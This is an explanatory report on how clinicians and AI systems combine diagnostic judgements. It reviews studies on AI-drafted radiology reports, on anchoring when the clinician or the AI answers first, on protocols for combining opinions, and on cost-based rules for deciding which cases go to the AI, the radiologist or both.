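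Part of the reason is probably that the physicians could examine the patient, read the record and use AMIE's transcript, so they could rule out possibilities that AMIE had to leave open. Language models may also tend to recommend too much. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises research on 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. A physician authorising an AI's plan should therefore consider what to remove as well as what to add.

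### Whether physicians used the transcript

Physicians returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of them (27%), they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary, which staff had to email because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. Physicians found the material helpful in 75% of the other 44 visits and somewhat harmful in one.

In interviews, physicians said they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. Some disliked having to think about the same patient twice, once when the transcript arrived and again before the appointment.

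Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The interviews support the idea in that title, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the visits went better than they would have without AMIE. The study also could not show that AMIE saves physicians time, because each conversation took up a supervising physician's time from beginning to end.

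### Radiologists who edit AI drafts

The evidence on physicians' time is better in radiology, where hospitals have used AI drafts in routine care. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a system at Northwestern University's 12 hospitals that drafts a report within seconds of an X-ray. The radiologist looks at the image, edits the draft and signs it.

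The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote before they started using the system.

| | Before the drafts | With the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds |
| Reports that later needed a correction | 16 (0.13%) | 17 (0.14%) |

Radiologists who did not use the system showed no similar change in speed over the period, which makes it more likely that the drafts saved the time. However, radiologists could choose when to use a draft, rather than being assigned drafts at random. If they tended to use them for simpler images, the true saving would be smaller.

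The correction rate includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. In a stronger check, radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports against the images, without knowing which half had been written with a draft, and found no difference in accuracy.

The radiologists also edited the drafts rather than simply approving them. For a typical chest X-ray, they changed, added or deleted about 31 words for every 100 in the draft, and for other X-rays about 63. Some of those changes would have been stylistic.

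In a separate part of the study, the researchers used the drafts to search for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. The search ran in the background and sent no alerts. It missed 9 of 33 cases, and the radiologist had described 8 of those as small, suspected or uncertain. A hurried radiologist might also overlook such subtle findings when reading a draft that doesn't mention them.

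### What a reviewer can catch in a draft

Researchers can plant errors in drafts to test whether reviewers notice them. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three readers simulated AI drafts for chest CT scans, half of which contained one to three deliberate errors. With the drafts, median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with a standard template, a difference that could be due to chance. The study included only 30 draft-based reports, too few to show how reliably the readers caught the planted errors.

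*For the record* reviews software that writes up consultations. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions may be especially hard to spot.

A reviewer also needs something to check the draft against. A radiologist has the whole image and can still see a finding that the draft omits. A doctor who edits a note of their own consultation can remember what the patient said. The physician who reviews a guardrailed AMIE case was not at the consultation and has only what AMIE asked and what the patient typed.

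| Mistake in the AI's draft | Can a physician who was not there catch it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The note leaves out pain that the patient mentioned | Yes, by comparing the note with the transcript | Links from each line of the note to the patient's own words |
| The note gives the wrong date for an operation | Sometimes, if the transcript or the record has the right one | The patient's record beside the draft |
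| AMIE never asked about weight loss | Only if the physician thinks of the question | A list of warning signs for each complaint |
| The patient forgot to mention a blood-thinning drug | Not from the transcript | The pharmacy record, or a call to the patient |
| The patient's abdomen is rigid, but nobody has touched it | No | An examination |
| The diagnosis is plausible but wrong | Sometimes, though the physician may anchor on it | Test results and follow-up |

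Better drafts may make it harder for reviewers to stay careful. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found incorrect sentences in 12.3% of AI-written reports and 11.0% of the original ones. If most drafts are fine, a reviewer who checks carefully will usually find nothing and may gradually stop looking. A department could monitor this by adding a few known errors to practice cases and counting how many its reviewers find.

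When an AI interviews the patient, the most useful safeguard may be an easy way for the physician to contact the patient. A physician who wonders whether the woman with pain under her ribs has had a fever can find out in a two-minute call. If the only options are to send the message or book a full appointment, a busy physician may send the message without asking.

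## Whether the clinician or the AI should assess a case first

A physician who reviews AMIE's draft reads the AI's diagnosis before forming their own. A hospital could reverse the order and have the physician commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In both arrangements, one party sees the other's opinion before answering and may anchor on it.

### Radiologists who answered first and rarely changed their minds

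Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. The display showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher.

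The eight who answered first made 10,560 assessments. After seeing the AI's assessments, they changed only 70 of their own, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people tend not to reopen a finished image because doing so takes mental effort.

The radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start followed it more often. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The red triangle had an influence of its own, which shows in findings just below and just above the 60% threshold:

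| AI's confidence | Marked present by radiologists who saw the AI at once | Marked present by radiologists who answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The first figure more than doubles, although a few points of confidence should make little difference. Part of that increase must come from the images, because there is also a smaller increase among radiologists who had mostly settled on an answer before any triangle appeared. The rest is probably anchoring, which mainly affected minor findings. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups were almost the same, at 67% and 65%.

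Anchoring on the AI helped radiologists when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues tested this on findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, where the reference answers are most reliable. When the AI was right, the radiologists who saw its answer immediately were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the others. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

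Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 90% for those who answered first. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. Sensitivity was also nearly the same in the two groups, at 84% and 83%.

Answering first did not take longer, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the study was small, the radiologists had no clinical history to work from, and they knew their answers would not affect any animal's treatment.

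### Physicians who scored lower than the AI they were using

Large language models made the question more pressing. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians a set of difficult written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references, and their median score was 76%. The median for those with only the usual references was 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

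Physicians with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than the ones they gave. Perhaps they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed good suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

### A randomised trial of both orders

The gap led some of the same researchers to design a system for collaboration. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician and tested it with 70 US physicians.

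The AI-first group read the AI's opinion before answering, and the AI-second group answered before consulting the AI. The AI offered five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. When it received a physician's answers along with the case, it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers.

The system then produced a synthesis of the two opinions, a table that listed each possible diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it, and the evidence for and against it. Physicians in the AI-second group saw the synthesis straight after the AI's opinion and had to decide whether to revise their answers. The synthesis was optional in the AI-first group, so the groups differed in more than the order of opinions.

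Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, and together they completed 254. Two physicians graded every answer without knowing who had written it. Of the 19 points, 15 were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and 4 were for the final diagnosis and next steps.

| | Conventional resources | AI second | AI first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43 | The same 43 | 27 | None |
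| Graded answers | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |

Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did with conventional resources. But the 75% score for conventional resources comes from the answers that the AI-second group wrote before consulting the AI, so that group's seven-point gain compares a second attempt with a first. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the case again.

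The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher overall than the AI-second group, but this difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily miss a smaller one. They also randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians instead of individuals, and the groups were unequal in size.

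The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. These answers would affect a patient most directly, but they make up only 4 of the 19 points, so the advantage adds 1.9 percentage points to the overall score (8.9 × 4 ÷ 19). The groups did equally well on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weaker than it appears because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the statistical test did not account for each physician having answered several cases.

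The paper gives two scores for the AI alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The 87% is an average, and the 90% appears to be the median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%. The physicians' scores are also averages, so 87% is the fairer figure to compare with them. That average, based on only 30 answers, is not significantly higher than either group's score.

Physicians in the AI-second group changed their minds much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This may be because the AI gave them reasons in words, because the synthesis set out each disagreement, or because they had to choose whether to revise. It may also be because they were naming a diagnosis, while the radiologists were ticking findings on an X-ray.

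All six cases came as written summaries, so someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and decided what to include. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order works best while a physician is still gathering the facts. Language models may also perform better on written cases than with real patients, because they are trained on so much text of that kind.

### How an AI anchors on a clinician

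Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analyses often resembled what the physician had just written. They sampled 58 encounters, 29 from each group, and checked whether the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of the encounters where the AI had seen those diagnoses. They also matched AI analyses from the AI-first group with physicians' answers to the same cases, which the AI had not seen, and found all three diagnoses in only 3% of the AI's lists. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

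The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference was large. It occurred even though the AI was told to ignore the physician's answers at first. A language model produces its reply from all the text in the conversation, including any part it is told to disregard.

An AI's agreement with a physician is harmless when the physician is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the physician is wrong. Eight models in 21 configurations worked on each of 61 published cases alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis.

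The expert's reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to list the correct diagnosis. Some of this gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely to list it, but the effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4o's rate dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5's dropped by 10.4 points without extended reasoning and by between 1.7 and 4.4 with it. Newer models may be even harder to mislead, and a hospital can test its own model by running the same cases with and without a wrong suspected diagnosis.

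The misleading input also contained next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Across all the models the figure was 32.1%, but it fell to 5.3% when the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Telling the AI that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input in the three models the researchers tested this way.

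### When a clinician's anchoring helps

Clinicians who see an AI's opinion first tend to move towards it, and whether that is good depends on who is right when the two disagree. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a set of cases, and one of them is right each time. If the doctor sees the AI's opinion first, they adopt it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. If they answer first, they switch to it in 40% of the cases where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. These rates are invented, but they reflect the pattern Fogliato and colleagues found, in which people who answer first resist both good and bad advice.

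If the AI is right in 70 of the 100 cases:

AI first = 0.8 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 68 correct

Doctor first = 0.4 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 = 55 correct

If the AI is right in only 30 of them:

AI first = 0.8 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 correct

Doctor first = 0.4 × 30 + 0.9 × 70 = 75 correct

A department should therefore collect cases on which its clinicians and its AI disagree and find out which was right, as well as measuring how accurate each is overall.

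Assessing a case first does not fully protect a clinician from being misled by the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had made a correct diagnosis sometimes switched to the AI's wrong one.

People may prefer the order that works less well. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help for people counting brief awakenings in sleep recordings, given either from the start or as a check at the end. Undercounting was about 24 percentage points lower with the check at the end. Many participants still preferred having the AI from the start because they felt faster and more confident.

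### Keeping the two opinions apart until both are complete

Neither party can anchor on an opinion it has not seen. A hospital could therefore prevent both kinds of anchoring by having the physician and the AI work separately and comparing their answers afterwards:

1. The software sends the AI the facts of the case without the physician's opinion, and stores its answer.
2. The physician records a diagnosis and next steps without seeing that answer.
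3. The software displays both answers and points out where they differ.
4. The physician makes the final decision, and gives a reason for rejecting the AI's view on anything serious.

Everett and colleagues wanted the physician and the AI to assess each case independently, but neither group in their trial did this. In the AI-first group, the physician had read the AI's opinion, and in the AI-second group, the AI had read the physician's. Testing independent assessment would have required a third group, so the case for it rests on what the trial showed about anchoring rather than on a measured improvement.

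It should add little delay, because the AI can work while the physician is thinking. But physicians might leave their answers unchanged, as the veterinary radiologists did. The AI can also omit the synthesis, as it did in 10% of the AI-second cases. Ordinary software that always displays the two stored answers would be more dependable than relying on a language model to present them. It would also stop the AI from softening its original answer after reading the physician's.

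Keeping the two opinions independent is difficult because a scan request may include the physician's suspected diagnosis, such as "suspected clot". The hospital can withhold that diagnosis until the AI has produced its own, but the AI still needs contextual information, such as whether the patient had a bleeding ulcer last week.

### Four protocols compared in four settings

There are ways to combine a clinician's judgement with an AI's other than showing each the other's answer. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared four protocols, or sets of rules for combining the two judgements.

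| Protocol | How it works | Human judgements per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | The clinician sees the AI's advice along with the case | 100 |
| Inhibition | The clinician answers, sees the advice, then gives a final answer | 200 |
| Displacement | The clinician never sees the AI's answer; if the two disagree, another clinician decides without seeing either answer | 100, plus one for each disagreement |
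| Replacement | The AI decides alone | 0 |

The count for inhibition exaggerates the work, since confirming an answer takes less time than reaching one.

The researchers used data from 14 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, or heart tracings), 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees watching endoscopy videos of the gut. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

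| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| Traditional | 84 | 82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Inhibition | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Displacement | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |
| Replacement | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |

The traditional protocol did better than inhibition in both settings that tested it, by 7 points for MRI and 16 for ECGs. Like the trial by Everett and colleagues, this suggests that seeing a fairly accurate AI's advice early tends to raise scores. Inhibition also did worse than the AI alone in every setting except spine X-rays, which suggests that clinicians often kept a wrong first answer. The MRI and ECG studies used simulated AI advice, with an accuracy the researchers chose, so clinicians might respond differently to a real system.

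Displacement scored highest in three settings, although its lead over inhibition for spine X-rays could be due to chance. Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement by drawing answers at random from participants who had worked alone, rather than running it in a clinic or laboratory. Displacement brings in another clinician for disputed cases, so part of its advantage comes from having more people. At the rates of agreement in these studies, 100 cases would need about 132 human readings for MRI and 126 for endoscopy.

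A formula explains why displacement did well for MRI and badly for ECGs. For a yes-or-no question, suppose each clinician is right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if both clinicians would be right, or if exactly one would be and the AI is right too:

Displacement accuracy = H² + 2H(1 − H)A

For the MRI study, H was 0.76 and A was 0.80, which gives 0.87, the same as the simulation. Rearranging the formula shows when displacement beats the AI alone:

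A < H² ÷ (H² + (1 − H)²)

When clinicians are right 76% of the time, asking another clinician to settle disagreements gives a better result unless the AI's accuracy exceeds about 91%. When clinicians are right 54% of the time, as in the ECG study, that limit is only about 58%. The ECG software was right 70% of the time, so asking another clinician made the result worse.

The formula is probably too optimistic, because a case that is hard for one clinician is often hard for the next. For endoscopy, it predicted 89%, but the simulation gave 85%. A hospital can still use the formula as a quick test. If it shows little benefit even with independent errors, displacement is unlikely to be worth the extra readings.

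### An expert who guides the AI

A clinician's opinion can also serve as an input to the AI's decision. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tried this on a difficult prediction in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. Doctors often inject a contrast agent before a brain scan because some tumours take it up and become easier to see. Eleven radiologists and an AI used scans taken without the agent to predict whether a tumour would take it up. Each radiologist read 100 scans alone, then read them again within the same week with the AI's prediction.

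| Who decided | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist, with the AI's prediction | 74.3% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| AI, with the radiologist's opinion | 84.1% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients with and without the feature. The radiologists improved with the AI's help but remained well below the AI alone, much as the physicians in the 2024 trial did. Radiologists in Rajpurkar's chest X-ray experiment also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

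Ruffle and colleagues used a statistical rule to combine the AI's prediction with each radiologist's answer and stated confidence, so that the radiologist could influence the result where the AI was uncertain. They did this after the radiologists had finished, and nobody guided the AI while it worked. The gain of 1.7 points is small, and the confidence intervals with and without the radiologist overlap heavily. Adding the radiologist's input raised the AI's specificity from 72.7% to 77.9% but lowered its sensitivity from 92.0% to 91.0%.

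The effect on the AI's confidence may be more useful. Working alone, the AI gave all its wrong predictions a confidence of 10 out of 10. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' opinions lowered the average confidence for wrong predictions to 6.7, compared with 8.4 for correct ones. A department could use low combined confidence to decide which patients should have the contrast agent anyway.

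A fixed rule for combining the two opinions is more consistent than a person, because it gives the AI the same weight however busy the day is. But it cannot account for an unusual case in which the radiologist knows something decisive, so a hospital using it would have to let the radiologist overrule the result.

### Choosing an order

No trial has compared all these arrangements on the same patients. The table is a reasonable starting point for a department that plans to measure its own results.

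| Situation | Arrangement to try | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is usually right when it and the clinicians disagree | AI first | Clinicians who see good advice early are more likely to use it | Moderate: better scores in the MRI and ECG studies, and on part of one randomised trial |
| The clinicians are usually right when they disagree | Clinician first | Clinicians who have committed to an answer are harder to mislead | Weak: a small study of veterinary radiologists |
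| Each catches different errors, and a missed diagnosis is serious | Independent answers, then a comparison | Neither can anchor on the other at the start | Indirect: studies show the anchoring, but none has tested the remedy |
| The question is yes-or-no, and a second skilled clinician is available | Displacement | The second clinician reads only the disputed cases | Weak: simulations in four settings |
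| The AI is much more accurate but overconfident when wrong | AI decides with the expert's opinion as an input, and the expert can overrule it | The expert's doubts lower the AI's confidence | Weak: one analysis after the readings were over |
| A trainee is learning to diagnose | Trainee first, then the AI | The trainee practises forming an opinion | None on learning in these studies |
| Nobody knows who is right when they disagree | Clinician alone, while the AI runs unseen | The department can collect disagreements without affecting care | Not needed: this is a way to gather evidence |

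## Deciding which cases go to the AI, the clinician or both

A department can use different arrangements for different patients. To allocate cases well, it needs to know how accurate the AI, the clinician and the two together are on each kind of case.

The most detailed evidence comes from Rajpurkar's experiment with 227 radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use it in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* to work out why seeing the AI's predictions did not help on average, and who should read which films.

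### Switching the AI and the clinical history on and off

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. They saw each X-ray either alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history, which the AI did not have, contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

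Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's readings across conditions. In one group, 159 radiologists worked under all four conditions but never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read films from the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read films from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller groups show how a radiologist's opinion of a film changed when they could also see the AI's prediction.

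Because most of the findings have no definitive test, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every film with the patient's history. They counted a finding as present if the average of the radiologists' probability estimates was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, which are airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

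Against this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. But when radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's and, on average, no closer to the experts' answers. Reading also took about 4% longer.

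The clinical history reduced the average distance from the experts' answers by 4%. The improvement is small, and part of it may come from the study design, because the experts had also read the history. Still, it directly measures the value of contextual information.

### When the prediction helped and when it hurt

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave a middling one. The prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that the film showed nothing. Very high AI probabilities were too rare to support a firm conclusion about their effect.

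About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well.

The harm from uncertain predictions means that radiologists must have made some mistake besides giving the AI too little weight. Radiologists who used all their information correctly would not do worse on average when given more, since they could ignore it. Giving the AI too little weight would reduce the benefit but not cause harm, because they would still move in the right direction, just not far enough.

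### Putting a number on how radiologists update

Agarwal and colleagues use log-odds to describe the radiologists' reasoning. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |

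Odds are convenient because new evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the finding is present divided by its probability if the finding is absent. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a researcher can estimate how much weight a person gives to each term in the sum.

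For the two main findings, the estimates were:

New log-odds = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + 0.88 × own log-odds

A perfect reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own view and the AI's prediction. The radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight but showed automation neglect, giving the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight it should have had.

Take a radiologist who thinks there is a 30% chance of an opacity and then sees an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 3:

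Own view: 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.75

AI's prediction: 0.26 × log(3) = 0.26 × 1.10 = 0.29

New log-odds = −0.75 + 0.29 = −0.46, or a probability of about 39%

If the radiologist had given both parts full weight, the answer would have been 56%. About two of the nine points between 30% and 39% come from the weight of 0.88, which pulls any estimate slightly towards 50%, rather than from the AI's message.

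### Counting the same evidence twice

The ratio of 3 is correct for someone who has not seen the film. The AI's result comes from the same film the radiologist has read, so it partly repeats evidence the radiologist has already used.

Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity. A likelihood ratio of 3 then corresponds to an AI prediction of about 35%. That is more than twice the usual rate, so it would raise suspicion in someone who knew nothing else about the patient. But this radiologist has already noticed a doubtful shadow. On films with a shadow like that, the AI might usually give 60% when the opacity is real and 35% when it is not, so for this radiologist a prediction of 35% is evidence against an opacity.

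If such a prediction is 1.5 times as likely without an opacity as with one, the correct likelihood ratio is 1 to 1.5:

New odds = 0.43 ÷ 1.5 = 0.29, or a probability of about 22%

The radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 30% to 22%, but raised it to 39%. Agarwal and colleagues call this error "signal dependence neglect": people treat two overlapping sources as if they were independent. A model in which radiologists ignored the overlap fitted the data much better than two models in which they allowed for it. In the data, as in the example, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, while a perfect reader would have lowered them.

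Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap should affect them. Error here means the difference between the radiologist's probability and the experts' answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
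| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Average change = 0.251 × (−0.095) + 0.524 × 0.032 + 0.225 × 0.042 ≈ +0.002

A large improvement on a quarter of the readings and a smaller deterioration on the rest add up to almost nothing.

The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is firmer than the evidence for automation neglect. Something a radiologist rates as 30% likely may turn out to be true more or less often than that. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own estimates for this, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at 53% instead of 39%, even further from the right answer.

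A hospital that responded to the study by telling its radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the neglect, but it would also worsen their errors in cases where the overlap misleads them.

### When a human reading is worth its cost

If radiologists cannot combine the two opinions well, a department can decide in advance which films get which treatment. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the AI runs on every film at no extra cost. Its prediction then determines whether the film goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. For each option:

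Total cost = cost of a missed finding × expected loss + cost of the reading

The department picks the option with the lowest total. A radiologist is therefore worth using when the harm avoided exceeds the cost of the reading:

Cost of a miss × (AI's expected loss − radiologist's expected loss) > cost of the reading

Suppose a radiologist's reading costs $10 and, for films with a certain AI score, lowers the probability of a miss from 0.10 to 0.06. The reading is worth paying for if a miss costs more than 10 ÷ 0.04 = $250. It prevents $40 of expected harm if a miss costs $1,000, but only $4 if a miss costs $100.

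The expected loss also includes false alarms. The researchers estimated from the radiologists' choices about follow-up that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss. An expected loss of 0.10 could therefore mean that the AI misses a finding on 6% of the films and raises a false alarm on 8% (0.06 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.10).

The figures below are invented but follow the pattern in the experiment. They illustrate the rule when a miss costs $500 and a reading costs $10.

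| AI's prediction | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 × $500 = $10 | 0.04 × $500 + $10 = $30 | 0.03 × $500 + $10 = $25 | AI alone |
| 20% | 0.10 × $500 = $50 | 0.06 × $500 + $10 = $40 | 0.07 × $500 + $10 = $45 | Radiologist alone |
| 45% | 0.25 × $500 = $125 | 0.15 × $500 + $10 = $85 | 0.18 × $500 + $10 = $100 | Radiologist alone |

In the first row, the AI's prediction improves the radiologist's reading, but the AI alone is better still and saves the $10. Assistance is so rarely the best option because most of the films on which it helps do not need a radiologist.

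### How many films each party gets

For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, but they take part in only 51% even when a miss is extremely expensive. In most of those, they work without the AI's prediction. The AI decides the rest alone because it is at least as accurate as radiologists on them, so paying for a reading would gain nothing.

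An unassisted radiologist who reads every case spends 2.8 minutes per patient and makes errors equivalent to about 12.4 misses per 100 cases. The most accurate allocation lowers the equivalent number of misses and cuts the $10 reading cost by $4.90. Reading time falls to about 1.4 minutes per patient if the films sent to radiologists take as long to read as the average film.

If radiologists instead combined the two opinions perfectly, the rule would assign a growing share of films to a radiologist with the AI as the cost of a miss rose above about $100. Even at $10,000 per miss, it would leave 21% of films to the AI alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision as the AI on those films.

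A department has to choose a figure for the cost of a miss, because the experiment cannot provide one. The right figure depends on the finding and the patient. Few people would put the cost of a missed pneumonia as low as $100, so the results for expensive misses are more relevant to a hospital.

These results support Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a more detailed rule that Rajpurkar has also proposed. Under this rule, the AI reads the cases it is confident about, clinicians read the rest, and clinicians see the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. In the symposium's account of the experiment, errors fell by 10 percentage points when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident.

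Rajpurkar's rule takes account of the clinician's own doubt, which the allocation rule does not. But its parts may conflict, because if the AI has already taken all its confident cases, an unsure radiologist who asks for its opinion will mostly get uncertain predictions, which are the harmful ones. A department could avoid this by setting two thresholds. The AI would report a film alone only when its confidence was very high. When its confidence was moderately high, the software would show its prediction to an unsure radiologist. Below that, the radiologist would read the film without seeing a prediction.

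### How overlap decides between assistance and automation

The experiment tested one AI at one level of ability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how the best arrangement changes as an AI improves.

In the model, the doctor and the AI each collect clues about the patient. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The doctor knows how reliable the AI is but treats its assessment as independent of their own.

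One of their examples shows how much independence matters. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83%. But if the AI only repeats evidence the doctor has already used, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who ignored the overlap would believe it was 83% and might begin treatment.

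To find the best arrangement, the model measures the strength of each source by its precision, which is higher when the source varies less around the truth. Let *p* stand for what is known before anyone examines the patient, *h* for the doctor's information, *a* for the AI's, and *λ* for the overlap. The average squared errors are:

Doctor alone = 1 ÷ (p + h)

AI alone = 1 ÷ (p + a)

Doctor with AI = 1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T², where T = p + h + a

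The term with *λ* is the penalty for overlap. If *p*, *h* and *a* all equal 1, the doctor alone and the AI alone each have an error of 0.50. With an overlap of 80%, using the AI would reduce the error to 0.47 for a doctor who allowed for the overlap, but increase it to 0.51 for one who ignored it.

Solving the formulas for different AI strengths, with *p* and *h* still equal to 1, gives the following.

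| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | AI strength below 1.71 | Above 1.71 |
| 60% | AI strength below 0.40 | From 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | AI strength below 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

When the overlap is under half, even a weak AI helps. Above half, a weak AI does harm, and the doctor should not see its opinion until it improves. There is also a level of overlap beyond which assistance is never the best choice:

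Limit = ½ + h ÷ (2 × (p + h))

In this example the limit is 75%. Two readers of the same X-ray could easily exceed it, but a surgeon who has examined the patient and an AI that has searched ten years of notes probably would not.

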